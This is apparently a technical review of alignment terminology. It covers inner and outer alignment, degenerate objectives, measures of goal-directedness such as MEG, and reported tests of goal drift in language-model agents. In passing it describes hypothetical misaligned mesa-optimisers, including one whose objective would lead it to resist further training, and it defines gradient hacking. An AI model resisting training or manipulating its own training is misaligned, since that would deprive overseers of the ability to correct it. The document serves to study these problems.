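Hubinger's definition of outer alignment refers to "all models" that perform optimally, which suggests requiring all optimal policies to be acceptable here too. The verdict on the model that always goes to A is then defensible, since its objective does not favour A. But an observer who attributed the base objective to the same behaviour would reach the opposite verdict.

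Constant objectives also arise without anyone contriving them. The commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* noted that a constant function may be the only one consistent with everything a system does, even if the system pursues a clear goal within each of several ranges of situations. Suppose an agent heads for doors in small mazes and avoids them in large ones, and objectives may depend only on whether it ends up at a door. To fit its behaviour in small mazes, an objective must score ending at a door at least as high as ending elsewhere. To fit its behaviour in large mazes, the objective must do the reverse, so the two scores must be equal. The agent's behaviour is orderly, but its behavioural objective is constant and so has no single optimal policy by which to judge the agent's intent.

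The optimal policy for an indicator objective is whatever the model already does. A model with such a mesa-objective is therefore inner aligned if and only if its actual behaviour does well by the base objective, which makes inner alignment the same as robustness. Claims about inner alignment also no longer predict how more capable models would behave. The weak chess robot's indicator objective rewards exactly the moves that robot already makes, so its optimal policy involves no drugged tea and does not help predict the danger from the stronger robot.

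Similarly, intent alignment becomes impact alignment if the behavioural objective is an indicator. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* argues more generally that defining intent through the behavioural objective turns it into a fact about the system's actual impact, which makes it unclear why there should be two terms. The post proposes defining intent alignment through the mesa-objective instead. Inner and outer alignment would then imply it directly, and the remaining requirement would be "inner robustness", meaning that the agent pursues its mesa-objective well in new situations. This definition prevents an observer from attributing an indicator objective to a model that is searching for something else. It does not help if the search itself uses a degenerate criterion, and it does not apply to models without a mesa-objective. One commenter did not expect mesa-optimisers to appear in practice,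 and wanted a notion of intent that also covers messier and partly competing internal goals.

Hubinger's first implication, that inner alignment implies objective robustness, may also fail. He argues that it holds because a mesa-optimiser's behavioural objective should match its mesa-objective. But if degenerate objectives are allowed, a model that searches for doors also has constant and indicator functions as behavioural objectives, and these need not match what it searches for.

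### Errors of skill and errors of goal

The fourth claim is that a model competently pursues the wrong goal, rather than just losing ability. This is the failure that most concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

Suppose the maze agent meets a blue door for the first time and walks repeatedly into a wall. Under O_base, it failed through lack of skill. The same is true under O_alt if it could have reached a red object. Under its indicator objective, however, walking into that wall was the goal, and the agent achieved it perfectly. Every other mistake can be described in the same way, so every agent is capability robust, and every error under O_base shows that the agent has the wrong objective. A constant objective also makes every agent perfectly competent, because all actions score the same.

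A reviewer of Hubinger's terminology offered a harder case, an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a catastrophically unaligned system. The last of Hubinger's implications means that the researcher must lack either intent alignment or capability robustness. The reviewer thought the researcher was intuitively intent aligned, but could not see how they lacked capability robustness. One can answer that the researcher performed very badly, if their objective is to benefit people. But if an indicator objective is admissible, one can equally say that they performed perfectly on the wrong objective, and the same could be said of anyone who makes an honest mistake.

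The two kinds of error can be hard to separate even among sensible objectives. A comment on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* describes a hypothetical experiment whose results fit three objectives, X, Y and Z. If the agent then does badly at X in new conditions, it may lack ability, or it may never have been pursuing X. Knowing that its true objective was Y would settle the question, because poor performance on Y would then be evidence about its ability. Adding an indicator objective to the list makes it impossible to settle the question this way, because there is then always an objective on which the agent did perfectly.

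The Alignment Newsletter questioned the distinction between capability robustness and objective robustness on empirical grounds. It expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two. If so, the distinction would be blurred in practice even for a well-chosen objective space. Degenerate objectives cause a different problem, because they remove the distinction regardless of how models fail.

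All these difficulties disappear if O_base and O_alt are the only objectives considered. Heading for a red object in a maze with blue doors then shows that the agent has the wrong goal, and walking into walls shows that it lacks skill. The claims get their content from the short list of candidates, and the framework has no rule for drawing up such a list. A rule would at least have to specify what kind of thing an objective scores, and the base objective and the mesa-objective already differ in this respect.

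### Two objectives that score different things

The main argument of *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization*, published on the forum LessWrong, concerns the domains of the two objectives. A function's domain is the set of things to which it assigns values. Let S be the set of models among which training selects, and X the set of tasks, such as positions in the game of Go. Each model s in S gives an output s(x), such as a move, for each task x. The base objective is a function

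$$f : S \to \mathbb{R}$$

that assigns a number to each model. A mesa-optimiser m is a model in S that finds its output m(x) by searching another set Σ, perhaps a set of plans, for elements that score highly on its own function

$$g : \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}$$

Robust alignment requires the two objectives to agree, but f scores models and g scores plans. They score no items in common, so we can't check whether they agree by comparing their scores item by item, just as we couldn't with a critic's ratings of cooks and a cook's ratings of recipes.

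The post concludes that talk of a "gap" between the objectives is misleading and that robust alignment is either a very odd special case or impossible. It then concedes that the argument shows only that one cannot keep both this formalisation and the original framework, and that someone could define a comparison for a particular class of base objectives. This weaker conclusion is better supported, because nothing in the argument shows that the missing definition of agreement can't be supplied.

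Hubinger and colleagues sometimes give the base objective and the mesa-objective a common domain without comment. In their equation for a mesa-optimiser, both are functions of a policy, and in their maze example, both depend on where the agent ends up. But in their verbal definitions, the base objective is the criterion for selecting between systems and the mesa-objective is the criterion for selecting between outputs, so the reader has to decide which version they intended.

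### Finding a common domain

Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested several ways to make the objectives comparable. One imagined two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. The post's argument would imply that their preferences cannot conflict, because each robot searches over its own actions. But both are trying to change the same world in different directions, and one can express this by giving each a utility function over states of the world. For a base objective, this means scoring a model by the states it brings about. Another commenter pointed out that a base objective typically evaluates the world as humans or the training set-up describe it, whereas a mesa-objective evaluates the world as the model represents it. Comparing the two therefore still requires translating between these descriptions.

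A more formal reply compares the objectives on outputs for each task. It assumes that the base objective is an average over tasks of a score u*(x,o) for giving output o on task x. If ν is the distribution of tasks, then

$$f(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}\big[u^*(x, m(x))\big]$$

This is how an ordinary loss function works, apart from the sign. The reply also assumes a map φ that turns each plan in Σ into an output, and it lets the model's scores for plans depend on the task, written g_x. The mesa-objective's score for an output is then that of the best plan leading to it:

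$$u_m(x,o) = \max_{\sigma:\ \varphi(\sigma)=o} g_x(\sigma)$$

If two plans both lead to turning left and the model scores them 3 and 5, turning left gets the higher score, 5. An output that no plan leads to gets minus infinity or a very low number. Both u* and u_m now score outputs on tasks, and the commenter proposed measuring the distance between them.

The construction works, but a measure of distance would have to ignore harmless differences, such as a change of units. A more serious problem is that f does not determine u* on tasks that have probability zero under ν. If ν is the distribution of training mazes, all with red doors, any scores for mazes with blue doors give the same f. Inner alignment is largely about those mazes, so someone has to extend the base objective to them by stating the rule behind it, for instance that doors count whatever their colour.

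One commenter proposed a test that does not require f and g to share a domain. The test replaces g with another objective g′ inside the same model, keeps the search procedure, and checks whether the outputs do better by the base objective f. If they do, g was not fully aligned with f. The commenter admitted that this assumes the search procedure can be separated from its goal. The test also evaluates the objective only in combination with the search procedure. If the search minimises whatever objective it receives, as in Filan's maze program, replacing a good objective with its negative will improve the outputs, and the good objective will wrongly be classed as not fully aligned.

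A commenter on the post also objected that a system can plainly learn its base objective, and asked how a Q-table trained to convergence in a world with three states could have failed to do so. In reinforcement learning, a Q-table lists the estimated total future reward for each action in each state. The example shows that a system can learn to choose what the base objective favours. But the numbers in the table are not the rewards, and the system's good choices alone are not enough to tell which objective it has.

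Finally, EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* defines both the base objective, with the training data built in, and the mesa-objective as functions that assign a number to each setting of the network's parameters. (Gradient hacking is when a learned model influences the training process that modifies it.) One could also require each objective to assign the same number to models that behave identically on all inputs.

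### Which degenerate objectives each domain admits

Objectives can be comparable and still not be meaningful. Suppose objectives are compared by outputs and tasks, and an image classifier's base objective gives 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. Its indicator objective gives 1 for the label it chooses. If the classifier never errs, the two objectives are the same function and the distance between them is zero. If it errs on some images, they differ only on those images. This test of inner alignment would therefore measure only the classifier's accuracy.

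Other domains exclude some indicator objectives. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* separates an agent from its environment and distinguishes actions, observations, environment states and internal states, any combination of which an objective may depend on. If an objective depends on the internal state and the action, every rule that assigns an action to each internal state has an indicator objective. If it depends on the action alone, an agent that takes different actions at different times fits only an objective that values those actions equally. The table applies the same reasoning to each domain.

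| What the objective scores | Which systems have an indicator objective |
|---|---|
| Actions alone | Those that always take the same action |
| Internal states and actions | All that fix one action for each internal state |
| Outputs on tasks | All that fix one output for each task |
| States of the two-state world | Those that go to one state and remain there |
| Parameters of the network | All |

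Whether an indicator objective is empty can also depend on its domain. An indicator objective defined over parameters gives 1 to every setting that produces the present model's behaviour and 0 to all others. Unlike Shah's twitching robot, a model that searched for ways to satisfy this objective would have a reason to resist further training.

Defining objectives over states of the world is the most restrictive choice in the table only if a state does not include a complete record of past actions. If it does, an objective over states can express anything that an objective over histories can, and every deterministic policy again has an indicator objective.

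Behaviour usually does not reveal the right domain for an objective. In an example from *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. She may care about the real environment, or she may care only about her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering the simulation. Both objectives produce the same refusal, so a theorist who wants to exclude one needs some other reason to do so.

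A constant objective can be defined over any domain. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* considers an environment consisting of a single switch, which the agent can toggle or leave alone. The post concludes that an optimal agent that always toggles the switch does not care only about the environment, since an agent that preferred one position would stop once the switch was in it. This inference fails if both positions have equal utility. The post sets this case aside as having "measure 0", meaning that utilities drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be exactly equal. A commenter objected that the zero utility function makes everything optimal. The response was to assume that every trajectory has a different utility, which seemed plausible for a complicated objective over a limited domain but not for a simple objective over states of the world. This assumption excludes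 constant objectives, but it also excludes O_base, which gives the same score to every path that reaches a door.

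## Limiting which variables an objective may depend on

An indicator objective rewards a system for the actions it takes, so it has to refer to those actions. The simplest way to exclude such objectives is to let an objective depend on the outcomes of a system's actions but not on the actions themselves. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build a numerical score that can apply this condition. They exclude utility functions fitted to a single policy by leaving the system's actions out of the variables that the utility function may use. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

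### Rewards on states alone

Suppose the agent's reward at each step in the two-state world depends only on the state it is in. Staying and switching then earn the same immediate reward, and an action matters only because of the state it leads to. The agent can reach either state from either state in one step, so the value of acting optimally from state s is

$$V^*(s) = R(s) + 0.9\,\max\{V^*(A),\, V^*(B)\}$$

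The last term is the same for both starting states, so V\*(A) − V\*(B) = R(A) − R(B). If A has the higher reward, the agent should choose whichever action leads to A. The table gives the value of each policy when R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0.

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always switch | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Go to A | 10 | 9 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0 |

"Go to A" is the only optimal policy when A has the higher reward, and "go to B" is the only one when B does. The other two policies are optimal only when the rewards are equal, which makes the objective constant. Rewards that depend on both states and actions could make any of the four policies the only optimal one.

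The condition rules out some sensible objectives that concern actions. An agent that loses 1 whenever it switches and nothing when it stays will always stay, and saving effort is an ordinary goal. Yet an observer who allows only state-based rewards can attribute only a constant objective to this agent. The same would happen with someone who refuses to lie whatever the consequences, if the observer recorded only the consequences.

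A similar restriction applies to agents that choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao et al., 2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such an agent's policy to come from a reward that does not depend on actions. Many policies do not meet it. In the two-state world, the agent must be equally likely to end its step in A whether it starts in A or B. If that probability is 80% and the observer knows how noisily the agent chooses, the reward is also fixed up to a constant. On the usual scale for noise, R(A) exceeds R(B) by log(4)/0.9, or about 1.54.

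Whether the reward is fixed in this way depends on the environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) connects this to a different method, observing two agents that share a reward but discount the future at different rates. The shared reward can be recovered from the two agents, up to a constant, in the same environments where an action-independent reward can be recovered from one agent. Assuming that the reward does not depend on actions can therefore replace observing a second agent, but only if the assumption is true.

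### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Barring objectives from depending on actions does not rule out constant objectives. MacDermott and colleagues deal with these by replacing the yes-or-no test of optimality with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The idea comes from Dennett, who held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

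The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards or away from it. S is the position of the cheese, D is the mouse's move, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese. An observer proposes that D is a decision and that it serves a utility function U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

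The observer then has to work out what behaviour U would lead one to expect. Expecting perfect behaviour would be too strict, because a clumsy agent can have a goal too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still reaching it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. (Their measure of randomness is entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

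$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

Such a policy is soft-optimal, and β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably, and a negative β makes it favour the worst.

MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

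$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over all the system's decisions. Pa_D stands for the variables a decision directly depends on, such as the position of the cheese, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The expectation is taken under the system's actual policy π, so a prediction scores well if it gives high probability to what the system does.

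Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The table uses natural logarithms to show how well different values of β predict this.

| β | Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average log-probability of the mouse's moves | Gain over a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 60% | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.47 | 95% | −0.64 | 0.05 |
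| ∞ | 100% | −∞ | −∞ |

The best prediction has β = log 2, or about 0.69, and the mouse's MEG is 0.19. Higher values of β do worse because they give too little probability to the mouse's frequent mistakes. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the prediction keeps improving as β grows, so the average log-probability approaches 0 and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

A constant objective scores zero for every policy. It gives all options the same expected utility, so the exponentials in the soft-optimal policy are equal and the prediction is a random guess for any β. The same is true of any objective under which all policies do equally well, such as a reward built from a potential alone.

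MEG excludes indicator objectives only when the observer keeps the system's actions out of U. If U may depend on both the position of the cheese and the mouse's move, it can assign 1 to whatever move the mouse makes for each position. Any mouse with a fixed response to each position then scores 0.69, including one that always turns left.

### Bounds, scale and causal influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three desirable properties. First, multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged. Policies with equal expected utility before the change still have equal expected utility after it, so the family of most random policies stays the same.

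Standard IRL methods based on entropy lack this property if one inserts a known utility function directly. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the prediction has an average log-probability of −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, although the two functions represent the same preferences. MEG avoids this discrepancy because it uses the best β for each function, and doubling U halves that β.

The second property is that MEG lies between two bounds:

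$$0 \le \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) \le \sum_{D} \log |\mathrm{dom}(D)|$$

The lower bound holds because the random guess is always one of the available predictions. The upper bound holds because no log-probability exceeds 0. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely optimal for U scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 13.9 for ten choices among four options. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

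A policy that is uniquely worst for U also scores the maximum, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0.69, the same score as one that always finds it. This is the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

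The third property is that MEG is zero for any utility function the system's decisions cannot affect. If no variable in U is causally downstream of a decision, all policies have the same expected utility, so the argument about constant objectives applies.

A further theorem concerns intermediate outcomes. If an observer does not know the utility function, they can choose a set of target variables and take the highest MEG that any utility function on those variables gives. Suppose that a system can affect some distant outcome T only by way of nearer outcomes S. Its MEG with respect to S is then at least as high as its MEG with respect to T. To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues give each value of S the average utility of the distant outcomes that follow from it:

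$$U_S(s) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t)$$

Every policy has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so any prediction available from T is also available from S. A system that is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes must therefore also look goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This helps an observer who cannot wait a week, but it also means that moving the target from distant outcomes back towards the actions can raise the score but never lower it.

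### Computing MEG over many steps

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of an action depends on how well the system will choose later. MacDermott and colleagues calculate this by working backwards from the last step n. The soft value of an action d in state s at step t, written Q_t(d,s), is

$$Q_n(d,s) = \mathbb{E}[U_n \mid d, s], \qquad Q_t(d,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{t+1}(d', s')\big)\right]$$

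Here s′ is the next state. The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, so for a large positive β, the term is close to the value of the best next action. The soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ).

The algorithm for a known utility function starts with some value of β. It then repeatedly computes the soft values and the resulting policy, subtracts that policy's expected utility from that of the policy under study, and changes β in proportion to the difference. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the random policy at β = 0 has an expected utility of 0. The difference is positive, so β rises until it reaches log 2, where the two expected utilities are equal. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so small steps find the best value.

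When the utility function U is unknown, a second algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG. Both algorithms require the observer to run other policies in the environment, so records of the system's behaviour are not enough.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its action would. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They measured MEG both for the environment's reward and for the best state-based utility function that a small neural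 network could find.

The first experiment varied how good the policy was. The agent took the best action except with probability ε, when it acted at random.

| ε | MEG, environment reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
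| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. For nearly random behaviour, even a flexible utility function on states has almost no predictive power, as an exclusion condition should ensure. However, at ε = 0.1 the fitted utility function scores more than ten times as high as the reward for which the policy was nearly optimal. This is probably because the agent slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. Another utility function can fit such slips better. A high score in the last column is therefore evidence that some objective on states predicts the behaviour, but that objective may not be the one that produced it.

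The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal along the top row and down the last column.

| Length of the goal region | MEG, environment reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MEG for the environment's reward falls by about half, though it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks strongly directed at a narrower goal containing only those squares. In the first row, the fitted score is lower than the score for the true reward, even though that reward is a function of the state. The search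 evidently missed that reward, which illustrates why the algorithm gives only a lower bound.

### Where the condition breaks down

The condition depends on a clear separation between actions and outcomes. A one-step version of the two-state world shows what happens without that separation. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability and acts once. The table gives the highest MEG of each policy for three choices of which variables the objective may depend on.

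| Policy | Next state | Starting state and action | Starting state and next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Go to A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Go to B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the objective may depend only on the next state, the score separates the policies, as it did in the calculation with discounted rewards. If it may depend on the starting state and the action, every policy gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that all deterministic policies have maximal goal-directedness with respect to their own actions if the class of utility functions is expressive enough. The utility function usually has to depend on the situation as well as the action. A mouse that always finds the cheese turns left half the time and right half the time, so a fixed preference for left or right predicts its moves no better than chance.

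They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. If each complete answer is treated as one decision, the utility of an answer to a prompt can be defined as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With β = 1, the soft-optimal policy is then identical to the model, so no policy could predict the model's answers better. The score is the logarithm of the number of possible answers minus the entropy of the model's answers. It therefore measures how predictable the model is, and a model that gave every user the same answer would get the maximum score.

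In the last column of the table, the objective depends only on states, but the two states together reveal the action. The indicator objective becomes possible again in the same way if the state includes a record of past actions, such as a server's log of every command. An observer can forbid objectives from using the log, but has to know which parts of the state record past actions, and these can include footprints and bank balances as well as logs.

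An observer can also exclude too many variables. Suppose a mouse always goes to the warmer side of the grid, and warmth is unrelated to where the cheese is. Its MEG is 0.69 with respect to warmth and 0 with respect to cheese, so someone who measured MEG only with respect to cheese would find no sign of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even when this evidence is lacking.

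Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that a score of zero is ambiguous. If the grid contains no cheese, every mouse has a MEG of zero with respect to cheese. But zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally directed at the missing cheese. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that captures the mouse whichever way it moves, and say that the verdict then depends on what "affecting" a utility function means. The definition settles this case, because all policies have the same expected utility and the score is therefore zero. But their first point stands, because zero can mean either that the mouse has no interest in cheese or that it has no opportunity to get any.

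Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to separate a goal from a slightly more specific one. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a variable that records only whether it got the cheese does not distinguish these goals. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is less of an objection to MEG than they suggest, since a score based on Dennett's view is meant to measure how well a description fits. But the difficulty of separating similar goals is a serious problem for inner alignment, where the differences between them matter most. As long as every door is red, the maze agent has the same MEG with respect to reaching a door and reaching something red. Excluding actions removes the indicator objective, but an observer would have to change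 the mazes to separate these two goals.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a rival measure that allows rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state. They compare two ways of generating a policy, rather than looking for the objective that fits it best. The first draws a reward function at random and takes a near-optimal policy for it, and the second draws a policy at random. The score is the ratio of the probabilities that the two methods produce the policy in question. Every deterministic policy has an indicator reward, so having one does not by itself raise a policy's score. The score depends instead on the share of all reward functions that lead to the policy.

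They estimate the ratio by training a classifier. In random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. For language models they used a looser analogy, fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems and scoring either a single random token or every token (a token is a word or part of a word). A classifier trained on the model's internal activations could distinguish the two versions, even on a second set of problems. This shows that the form of the training signal has a detectable effect on the network, but it is far from showing that either version has a goal.

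### Tests on language models

The main tests of language models in 2025 and 2026 avoid degenerate objectives more simply than MEG does. The experimenter gives the model a goal in its instructions and scores it on that goal alone. This works because an indicator objective is a problem only if the experimenter can choose the objective after seeing the behaviour.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure whether a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a given goal. If R is the model's result on a task, their score is

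$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{model}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where "full use" is the best result possible with the model's own abilities. If random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would produce 18 cm and the model builds 17 cm, the score is 2/3. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it does its best. A constant objective gives 0/0 and hence no score. An indicator objective would give every deterministic model a score of 1, so the protection comes entirely from the experimenter's choice of task.

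The tasks involve up to five virtual blocks, whose heights the model can measure only with random errors of about 10%. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated 10,000 attempts with errors of that size to find out how tall the model's towers should be. In other tasks, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random changes to its actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added.

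Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property.

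That property need not be a weak commitment to goals in general. Everitt and colleagues point out that they score only the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or to finish quickly. Measuring each block once is a good policy for finishing quickly. The test therefore avoids degenerate objectives but does not identify the objective that explains the shortfall.

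Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether models keep to an assigned goal over a long task. They had each model manage a simulated stock portfolio and told it, for instance, to maximise profits. They then used news reports and emails to press it to reduce carbon emissions instead. One of their scores for "goal drift" depends on the model's actions, measured by the share of available money it put into suitable stocks. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. Their other score depends on a state, the unsuitable stocks that the model still holds at the end. Both scores are legitimate because the experimenters fixed the goal before the model traded.

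With a plain statement of the goal, drift through actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful statement of the goal reduced this drift substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Later models resisted the same pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift by current holdings, from 0 if all the money is in suitable stocks to 1 if none is. They then had the newer models take over from the weaker GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned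 goal.

In another version, the models had to return from a temporary goal of low emissions to the main goal of profit. Several invested new money for profit but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the instructions required the models to use the whole budget. But in a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt explicitly included current holdings in the budget. Some apparent changes of goal may therefore be different readings of the instructions, and a score based on one assigned goal can't distinguish the two.

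Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal states as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids of different sizes and trained a second network to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. The evidence is indirect, because changing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves.

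Arghal and colleagues also tested whether other objects attracted the model by placing a key that opened nothing in some grids. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs and chose an optimal move 97.2% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They could detect the attraction because they had placed the key themselves and counted the moves towards it. If they had scored only progress towards the goal square, the attraction would have looked like an error rate of less than 3%.

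## Penalising complicated objectives and requiring that success be rare

An observer who cannot tell which variables record a system's actions cannot keep those variables out of its objective. Another approach lets an objective depend on any variable, but credits it only if few policies do as well by it as the observed policy does, and if it is shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains. The first requirement rules out constant objectives, because every policy does equally well by them. An indicator objective usually fails the second, because describing it generally means listing what the system does.

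### Counting policies and bits

Imagine an agent that comes to 20 junctions in a maze and turns left or right at each. It could follow any of 2^20 deterministic policies, or about a million. At each junction, one of the two turns leads to the nearest door. The objective "turn towards the nearest door" scores a policy by the number of junctions at which it takes that turn. The observer has a code for writing down objectives, and this one takes 6 bits. The credit that an objective gets for explaining the agent's policy is

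$$\text{credit} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{share of policies that score at least as well}} - \text{length of the objective in bits}$$

If the agent always turns towards the nearest door, its policy is the only one with a perfect score. That rarity counts for 20 bits, and subtracting the 6 bits needed to describe the goal leaves a credit of 14 bits. The observer would save the same 14 bits by telling a colleague the goal instead of listing the 20 turns, provided that the colleague could work out the turns from the goal.

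| Objective | Policies that do at least as well | Rarity in bits | Length in bits | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the nearest door | 1 in 2^20 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Make exactly the 20 turns the agent makes | 1 in 2^20 | 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| Constant | All | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Turn towards the door at the first junction | Half | 1 | 8 | −7 |

Neither requirement is enough alone. Requiring only that success be rare would give the indicator objective 20 bits, as many as the door objective, while penalising only complexity would favour the constant objective.

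The door objective can still have positive credit when the agent makes mistakes. If the agent takes the wrong turn at two junctions, 211 policies do at least as well, and the credit falls to 6.3 bits. With five wrong turns, 21,700 policies do at least as well and the credit is −0.4 bits, so the observer has no reason to mention the door objective.

The advantage of a real goal grows with the size of the maze. With 200 junctions, the indicator objective takes about 200 bits, while the door objective still takes 6 and gets a credit of 194. *Goals and short descriptions*, a post on goal-directedness, makes a similar point about an agent trained to leave a maze. It argues that what matters is how complicated the reward function is compared with the size of the environment, and the same short procedure recognises the exit of a larger maze.

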